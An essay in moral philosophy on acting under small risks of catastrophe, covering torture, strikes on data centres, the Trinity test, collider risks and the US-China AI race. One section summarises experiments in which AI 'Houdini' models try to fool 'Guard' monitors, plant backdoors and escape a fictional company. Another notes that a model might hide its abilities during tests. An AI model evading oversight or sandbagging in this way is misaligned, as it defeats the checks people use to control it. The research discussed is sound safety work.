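The legal philosopher David Luban thinks that the ticking-bomb scenario has misled people who write about torture. In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), he objects that its stipulations are a cheat, because real torture is certain to cause anguish but only might reveal something vital.

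That possibility is itself made up of several others. For torture to save anyone who would otherwise have died, the threat must be real, torture must stop it, and nothing milder must have been able to stop it. So

*q* = P(real) × P(works) × P(nothing milder works),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The ticking bomb case sets all of them to 1. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that a bomb exists, a 20 per cent chance that torturing the brother will reveal it in time, and a 50 per cent chance that nothing milder would. Then

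*q* = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03,

and more than 33,000 people must be in danger before the official may torture him. None of the individual numbers looks hopeless, but together they raise the bar more than thirtyfold.

Luban's main historical example shows how easily people forget this. In 1995 police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and assassinate the Pope. The torture may have saved thousands of lives. But the police had tortured him for weeks without knowing of any specific plot, so brutally that they were surprised he survived. As Luban argues, discovering the plot can't justify a decision they made before they knew about it.

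Luban concedes that a real ticking-bomb case could occur, for example if a government had good enough intelligence to identify a member of a terrorist cell but not to find the bomb. He mentions an Israeli case of roughly this kind, in which the interrogator got the information by tricking the prisoner rather than torturing him, so it isn't safe to assume that milder methods will fail.

Luban also asks whether officials may torture up to nine people for a one per cent chance of saving 1,000, if that chance is worth ten lives. A threshold deontologist who multiplies the number of lives by the probability of saving them can easily say no, because ten expected lives are far fewer than the 1,000 needed to justify torturing even one person. Luban then imagines fifty captives at Guantanamo, one of whom might know where bin Laden is. Under the combined function, torturing the other forty-nine would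 require saving about 25,000 expected lives, and Luban doubts that anyone could show that capturing bin Laden would save a single life. Multiplying therefore protects people in most ordinary cases, but not when the imagined disaster is vast.

His strongest argument is about institutions. Governments that torture write policies, train interrogators and leave senior officials to decide which prisoners qualify, rather than improvising once in an emergency. Luban reports that Israel's Supreme Court withdrew its earlier tolerance of mild torture in 1999, when interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. People inside such a system will probably overestimate *q*, and the error matters most when the stakes are enormous. An official who estimates one per cent when the true figure is one in a million makes the case for torture look 10,000 times stronger than it is.

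In *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2008) goes further and defends "the unthinkable" as a moral category that is dangerous to disturb. On this view, the brother is already in danger once someone begins calculating how many lives his torture is worth. That is a reasonable attitude for a police force, which faces many suspects and few bombs, but it is less helpful to a government that really does face a small chance of losing everyone.

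### Bombing a data centre

Some proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe involve that sort of chance. They concern *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might escape human control or give its owner power over every other country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They would use methods such as covert sabotage and cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* argues both that states will behave this way and that MAIM should be strengthened.

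*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a similar power. The treaty would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. On credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member state could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The rules would also apply to countries that never joined the treaty or had left it. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker may not take territory and must publicly state its reasons and its conditions for stopping.

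Now suppose that a government is considering a missile strike on a foreign data centre, which would kill 200 innocent people, such as cleaners and people living nearby. The combined function requires at least 100,500 expected lives. The government makes these (invented) estimates, each assuming that the answers above it are yes:

| Question | Chance |
|---|---|
| Would superintelligence built this way kill everyone? | 10% |
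| Would this project build it if nobody attacked? | 5% |
| Would the strike prevent the disaster and not just delay it? | 20% |
| Would everything milder fail? | 50% |

Multiplying the four gives 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. With 8 billion people at stake, the strike saves 4 million lives in expectation, about forty times what the function requires.

Nobody has good evidence for several of these numbers. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that we have no idea how hard it is to sabotage AI development. Delaney tries to estimate the related probability that threats of sabotage would restrain the United States. He gives a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent that China would then sabotage American AI development effectively, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down, which makes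 about 25 per cent overall. That is the chance of slowing AI development by at least six months, and a six-month delay might not save anyone.

The draft treaty requires an attacker to have "credible evidence" only that somebody is breaking the rules in order to build superintelligence. The attacker doesn't need evidence that the project would succeed, or that success would be fatal, because the treaty already declares superintelligence a threat to everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, which is why they recommend a cautious limit. That uncertainty is a good reason for a low limit on training, but a weaker reason to kill people near a data centre that has exceeded it.

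The estimates also leave out what happens after the strike. If the strike had a one per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cause 10 million expected deaths and save only 4 million people. If the constraint against killing also protects those billion people, the attacker would need to keep the chance of war below about one in 130,000. An attacker could reply that the constraint should apply less strictly because the country that retaliated would be mainly to blame for the war. But bombing a nuclear-armed state would probably fail even a simple comparison of expected deaths with lives saved. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable.

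Supporters of MAIM deny that such threats are aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* calls them self-defence and argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. This may weaken the claims against being harmed of the leaders who order the project, and perhaps those of its senior engineers. But many engineers may believe their system is safe, and the cleaner, the family next door and a third country that a wider war would devastate aren't attacking anyone.

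### Risks that forbid a race without justifying an attack

People who oppose racing to build superintelligence often say that even a small chance of extinction is too much. Those who say this have to explain why the same small chance doesn't permit a state to bomb the racers.

Part of the answer is that killing people requires more justification than failing to save them. Suppose a race has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. By the formula for risky acts in the avalanche case, the racing state would have to save about 4 million people to justify it:

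1/1,000,000 × (500 + 500 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 4,000,000.

A rival that could certainly end the race by killing 200 innocent people would save only 8,000 expected lives, far fewer than the 100,500 needed to justify the attack. So both the race and an attack to end it can be wrong.

That gap closes quickly as the risk rises. The attack becomes permissible once it has about a one in 80,000 chance of saving everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and at that level the difference between killing and failing to save isn't enough to rule out killing the 200 people. Opponents of racing who accept such estimates have to base their case against the attack on the chance of war, the weakness of sabotage and the availability of milder methods. These are good reasons in many cases, but they are much weaker if the data centre belongs to a small country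 with no nuclear weapons and no powerful allies. This result is uncomfortable because it gives the people of weak countries the least protection.

It also matters who makes the decision. Suppose a project is actually harmless, but each of ten rival states has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must be bombed. If any one of them may act alone, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody bombs it is

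1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

If at least three states have to agree, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Governments' mistakes would be less independent than this assumes, because they share intelligence and read the same experts, but requiring agreement would still help. The draft treaty lets a single member act, and its Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could end up judging its own strike.

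Whether force is a last resort should also count heavily. Truman couldn't justify bombing Hiroshima as a way to prevent a slaughter he might have avoided by demanding less. Similarly, a state racing to develop AI can't justify bombing a rival that would have stopped in return for a promise to do the same. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that MAIM would be stable or effective, but says the scheme includes limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against others. A government that threatened its rivals while it kept racing would have trouble claiming that all milder options had failed.

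The hardest case is a state that has stopped its own work, offered a fair agreement and persuaded several other governments that the danger is real. If a strike on the remaining project would probably succeed without starting a war, it may well be permissible when harms are multiplied by their probabilities. An opponent of racing who still thinks the strike wrong could say that a small chance of disaster is a reason not to create a risk but never a reason to override a constraint. That position is consistent, but it brings back a sharp cutoff below which chances don't count, and an opponent who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent would have to set the cutoff above that.

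## The Trinity test: a wartime race and a possible risk to everyone

During the Second World War, American physicists raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In 1942 some of them asked whether the bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Their government was in a similar position to a state racing to build a dangerous AI system, except that the physicists had a good way to find out whether the danger was real.

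### Could the air burn?

The question of whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere came up at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces it to Edward Teller. Air is mostly nitrogen, and in the heat of the explosion two nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

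Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret, and they also discussed whether a bomb could ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could react. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe says he found it "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced the others.

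Emil Konopinski later made more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946. The reaction can spread only if each new region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every collision causes a reaction. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small only at temperatures that would require a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that size another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction.

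The report ends less confidently, mentioning a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, criticises the project for going ahead with the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, despite this doubt. But the report is dated thirteen months after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists believed beforehand.

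Some of the scientists may have had doubts. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity because they had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Before the test, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said this possibility never crossed his mind as he watched. He was worried that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

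In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that no explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would take both a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has.

### Compton's limit

Compton took the danger more seriously than Bethe did. In 1959 he discussed it with the novelist Pearl Buck, who was writing for the magazine *American Weekly*. Horgan reports that, according to Buck, Compton thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

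Buck also reported a number, but later writers disagree about it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites her article directly. In his account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had proved that the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and they put it slightly lower. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. Three in a million is probably the original figure, and "one in three million" looks like a slip that others repeated.

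Bethe rejected all such numbers. He thought ignition was impossible, not improbable, because no bomb could create the necessary conditions. When an article revived the story in 1975, he replied that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". These explanations fit together poorly, since Buck can hardly have misunderstood a number that Compton really gave her. Kent thinks Compton probably did give her the figure, because he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

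Kent agrees with Bethe that no calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no estimate of probability. But a person can reasonably give a probability to something that turns out to be impossible. Bethe was more guarded soon after the war, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He also said that Compton had never seen his calculations, so Compton had some excuse for worrying, though he could have asked to see them.

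### Slavery, extinction and the war with Japan

Compton's remark about the Nazis puts humanity's survival above any nation's. Walzer ranked them the same way. Even an American who cared only about Americans would have reason to agree, because an atmospheric fire would kill them all, whereas enslaved people, as Primoratz noted, can still hope for freedom.

Taken literally, the remark forbids any risk of extinction, but Compton would apparently have accepted a chance slightly below three in a million, so he was applying a threshold. Whether that threshold was low enough depends on what the bomb was for.

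The world's population in 1945 was about 2.3 billion, so a risk of three in a million amounts to 6,900 expected deaths. By the formula for risky acts in the avalanche case, with its invented weights, the test would have had to save about 3.5 million people:

3/1,000,000 × (500 + 500 × 2,300,000,000) ≈ 3,450,000.

In 1942, preventing Germany from getting the only atomic bomb might well have met that standard. By the time of the test, Germany had been defeated for two months, so the race against it no longer justified the risk. The alternative to using the bomb was now a longer war with Japan, and as Walzer argued about Hiroshima, the United States should first have tried to end that war by negotiating.

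Misstating Compton's number as one in three million makes the decision look much easier. The test would then have had to save only about 380,000 people, which a government could more plausibly have expected from a quicker end to the war.

### A limit for particle colliders

Kent wrote mainly about another scare. In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could start a runaway reaction and consume the earth. Two groups of physicists tried to set an upper limit on the risk, reasoning that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or blowing up stars at a noticeable rate. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's ten years was below two in 100 million. The other group's most cautious limit, in the final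 version of its paper, was one in 100,000.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. The physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets don't exist, which Kent doesn't dispute. He objects that they presented the bounds as reassuring on their own. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk as high as the first bound would mean 120 expected deaths, and one as high as the second would mean 60,000. Kent argues that the American government would never have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. If so, it shouldn't have relied on a bound that allowed for an equally bad risk.

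The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But Barrington's objection to ignoring small risks applies here too, because the number of people who could die has to matter somehow. The second group originally wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected.

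To find a better limit, Kent looks at British rules on nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the equivalent limit is

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year,

or one in a million billion. If future generations count as much as people alive now, Kent's limit falls to about 10⁻²².

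Some scientists compared artificial risks with natural ones. They suggested that if an asteroid has roughly a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity each year, a smaller risk from a collider may be acceptable. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes. He is right, since deaths caused by an asteroid violate no constraint.

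His own limit is hard to apply, though, because the argument for an experiment's safety may contain a mistake. Kent writes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one in a million chance of such an error is "far from negligible". If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is at least one in a million, however small a number the argument produced. Physicists would need several independent arguments to show that the risk is anywhere near as low as 10⁻¹⁵.

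Kent allows that the benefits of an experiment can justify some risk. Basic science might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and everyone can share in it, unlike the power from a reactor in another country. But defending an experiment by its benefits is different from claiming that its risk is negligible.

### The Faust parameter

Some people would accept a far greater risk in exchange for knowledge. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

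The table shows what these limits would mean for today's population of about 8 billion.

| Limit | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, from the rules on nuclear waste | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Compton, in the probable misquotation | 1 in 3 million | About 2,700 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in 1 million | 24,000 |
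| Aaronson | 2 in 100 | 160 million |

Häggström calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses" to build a single product on. He doesn't think the number settles the matter, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. That objection doesn't apply to the last row, because a 2 per cent chance isn't tiny.

The following month, Aaronson put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent as well. This was a forecast, while the Faust parameter is the highest risk he would accept. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing with extreme caution.

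Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a limit on the risk from AI development, and counts protection from other catastrophes as part of the reward. Including that protection changes the moral question, because preventing a nuclear war would save lives, which can count towards overriding a constraint. A correct theory of quantum gravity would be wonderful to have, but what each person gains by learning it isn't comparable to a life. Even if AI did save lives, under the formula for risky acts it would have to save about 80 billion people to justify a 2 per cent risk to everyone.

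Aaronson is entitled to take a 2 per cent risk with his own life to learn why the universe exists. Faust gambled only with his own soul, but a company or government that accepts this bargain accepts it for people who may not care about quantum gravity. Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent rather than the consent of every person, because giving everyone a veto would block almost any large engineering project. But American voters can't consent for Peruvians, so an election in one country would leave most of the people at risk without a say.

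### Thirty-five releases

Häggström has another objection, which applies even if 2 per cent is an acceptable risk for a single AI system. If OpenAI may release one model on those terms, it may presumably release the next one too, and so may its competitors. Suppose that there are 35 releases, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance that humanity survives them all is

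0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493,

so extinction is slightly more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life, the point at which the chance of having kept control falls to a half. If each release carries a 2 per cent risk of losing control, the half-life is about 34 releases. One of the groups that studied the Brookhaven collider overlooked how risk accumulates when it said that, given its bound on the risk, the machine was safe to run for 500 million years. A risk of two in 100 million every ten years would add up to about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the earth over that period.

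The risks from real releases would not be independent. If all the models used the same safety method and the only danger was a hidden flaw in it, surviving the first few releases would be good evidence that the rest were safe, and the total risk could be much lower than 51 per cent. But later models will be more capable, so a flaw that was harmless in the tenth might be fatal in the thirtieth.

A limit on the total risk is much more reasonable for extinction than for wrongful convictions. In the case of criminal trials, it seemed absurd because it would eventually force the courts to close. But each defendant faces only the risk of his own trial, whereas every AI release puts the same people at risk. Anyone who lives through the whole series of releases bears the combined risk and can object to it.

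### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate such risks before they build superintelligence. In the paper by Engels and colleagues, he and three students call the probability that powerful AI will escape human control the "Compton constant". Tegmark told The Guardian that companies must calculate a percentage and not just say that they feel good about it. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, they would create the political will for global safety rules. The newspaper reported that he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

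In the paper, AI models play games against each other. One model, the "Houdini", tries to get away with something, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. In Mafia, a party game, the Guards try to work out which player is secretly killing the others. In Debate, the Guard judges which of two persuasive models is right. In Backdoor Code, it looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames it tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping.

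Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. They compared each model's rating in a game with its rating for general ability, and used the trend to predict how models of other abilities would perform. A weak but trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

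For an AI with a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's, the best arrangement they found gives these results:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Tegmark presumably based his 90 per cent on the failure rates in the last two games. Those rates are a reason to doubt that weaker AI systems can reliably supervise much stronger ones. Debate is not very reassuring either, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

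But these numbers don't measure the chance that a real AI will escape. The experimenters instructed the Houdinis to beat the Guards, so at most the games estimate how often an AI would succeed *if it tried*. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that it would try, and oversight failed 90 per cent of the time when it did, the risk of escape would be 9 per cent. The results also depend on the choice of a 400-point gap, since oversight generally works better when the gap is smaller. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these games are very different from a real escape, and they expect more realistic ones to provide an estimate of the constant in future.

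### What a calculation can settle

The physicists at Los Alamos could settle their question because they knew what air is made of and understood the main ways hot air gains and loses energy. They didn't know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, but they knew the rate couldn't exceed one reaction per collision. Their calculation showed that the fire would still go out in this worst case.

No equivalent worst-case analysis provides reassurance about advanced AI. Nobody has a theory that predicts what a system will try to do from how it was trained, and experts' estimates of the danger range from negligible to overwhelming. Developers therefore rely on tests. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Nitrogen behaves the same way from one explosion to the next, whether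 or not anyone is observing it, whereas evidence that one AI model is safe may not apply to its successor.

This makes the burden of proof much more important than it was in 1945. In Kent's account of the interview, Compton would have stopped if someone had *proved* that the risk was above three in a million. Nobody can prove that about the next AI system, so by this rule its developers may go ahead. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small. Nobody can prove that either, so by his rule they must stop.

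Häggström's rule is fairer, because people in danger shouldn't have to prove that a stranger's project will kill them before they can object. It needs some restriction, or anyone could block any project by inventing a catastrophe. But leaders of the main AI companies have themselves warned that AI could cause human extinction. Compton's rule would be easier to defend if the developers were risking only their own lives.

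It also matters who calculates the risk. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable risks in advance, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. The Los Alamos physicists were checking their own bomb, and Tegmark's proposal would have AI companies check their own products. Anyone who knew enough physics could find a mistake in the Los Alamos calculation. But an outsider would have much more trouble checking a company's estimate that its AI had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, because so much of that number would depend on the company's judgement.

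## The American and Chinese race to advanced AI

In late 1944, Allied investigators discovered that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb, though the United States had been racing to build one first. American politicians now talk about a race with China to build advanced AI, and it is unclear whether China is racing, as it was with Germany. The goal is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every cognitive task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

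### What the two governments say and do

American officials say they want to win the race to advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) describes two senior lawmakers' fears that China is eroding America's lead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for such warnings and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

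According to The Wire China, one reported motive for the Biden administration's controls on chip exports was a lead in AGI. But the government has since let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reasonably take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

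*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI. Three days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and leading American companies signed a voluntary safety commitment. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

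Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and do not aim to achieve AGI. Chinese models trailed the best American ones by several months or more, and Chinese companies had far less money and computing power. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

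Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

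The public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying to build very powerful AI, but not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. A secret programme remains possible, but it would need an enormous number of advanced chips, which China is short of. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race. Some of them stand to gain from it. American AI companies have invoked the race when asking for more power plants, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data.

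### How large is the danger?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Franzen (2026) reports the estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but rejects the fear behind it. He thinks any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence, and that we could fight a hostile AI with friendly ones.

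The first of these arguments is weak. An AI might understand why human lives matter and not care, or it might harm us as a by-product of pursuing something else. Fighting back is a more promising idea, but it assumes that people will have AI systems that are powerful enough to win and reliably on our side. Alignment researchers worry that people may not be able to build such systems.

A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded. Median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5 per cent, though all these figures are informed guesses.

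They are also estimates of the total danger from AI. To judge a government's decision to race, we need to know how much racing would increase the probability of extinction. Someone who puts the total at 10 per cent might think that racing accounts for nine percentage points of that or almost none.

### The argument for racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the argument for it in *Against racing to AGI*. It rests on four assumptions:

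1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing or probably will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, which goes beyond the usual worry about a rival growing stronger. Poland lost its independence and eventually recovered it, but people living under a government with superintelligent police might never get that chance.

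A supporter of racing can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone. If China would build it anyway, an American pause would leave that danger in place and let China decide how careful to be. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for a year to make its system safe and still finish first. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Researchers may also need to study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and could use those systems to help solve the problem. If all this is right, racing makes extinction less likely, and people in countries outside the race, such as Peru, have reason to welcome it.

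Faster progress could also save lives directly. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 30 million people, or roughly 0.36 per cent of humanity. Someone who only compares expected deaths could accept up to that much extra risk of extinction for each year gained. Unlike most arguments for racing, this one gives equal weight to lives in every country.

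### The argument against racing

Winning the race might not let the leader dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the leader's AI may have to be much better than its rivals' to do so, not just one step ahead. Such a lead would be hard to keep. Observers generally place AI companies at about two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, which is not enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival can also train its own models on the outputs of better ones. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, an American pause would slow China down too, because its companies would have less to learn from.

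Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, and a failed test is useful only if someone can stop the system's development or release. A government that has promised to finish first will find it hard to order such a stop.

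Solving alignment would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that worry Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A small group could still use obedient AI to seize power. A country about to lose the race might start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could bring down one institution after another, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lost control. Laws and treaties might help with these dangers, but legislators and diplomats cannot speed up their work to match the engineers' pace.

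Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. A war could start without a reasoned decision. If leaders feared that AI would reveal where their nuclear submarines were, they might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting.

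They also question Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. It assumes that China would not attack first, that the United States could then impose a safety regime at an acceptable cost, and that its government would want to. The Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. A lead of several months, roughly what Chan describes, allows only several months of extra safety work, and only if the leader stops.

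Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute with scores for how well a country does. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Who races | Supporters' scores | Revised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 3 | 3 |
| Only your country | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' scores, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The revised scores reflect the extra dangers of a race and the doubts about the prize.

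But the revised scores don't quite support restraint. If the rival pauses, racing and pausing both score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and pausing 0. Racing never does worse, so a government that had no idea what its rival would do could still race. This changes only if mutual restraint is *better* than racing alone. It probably is, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and agree on common rules. It is far better if extinction would be much worse than domination, a possibility the paper mentions but leaves out of its scores.

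### A model with four outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when restraint is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it still builds superintelligence first, the system is safe. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which would be ruinous for both states.

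The result depends on four variables:

- The *capability gap* is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *Technological uncertainty*, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less reliably the more capable state wins.

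Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on the 2023 survey and on an older one in which experts put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. The figure is higher than the usual median for extinction because it also covers disasters such as permanently losing control of AI. No survey produced the figure, and nobody asked the experts how much of the danger would come from racing.

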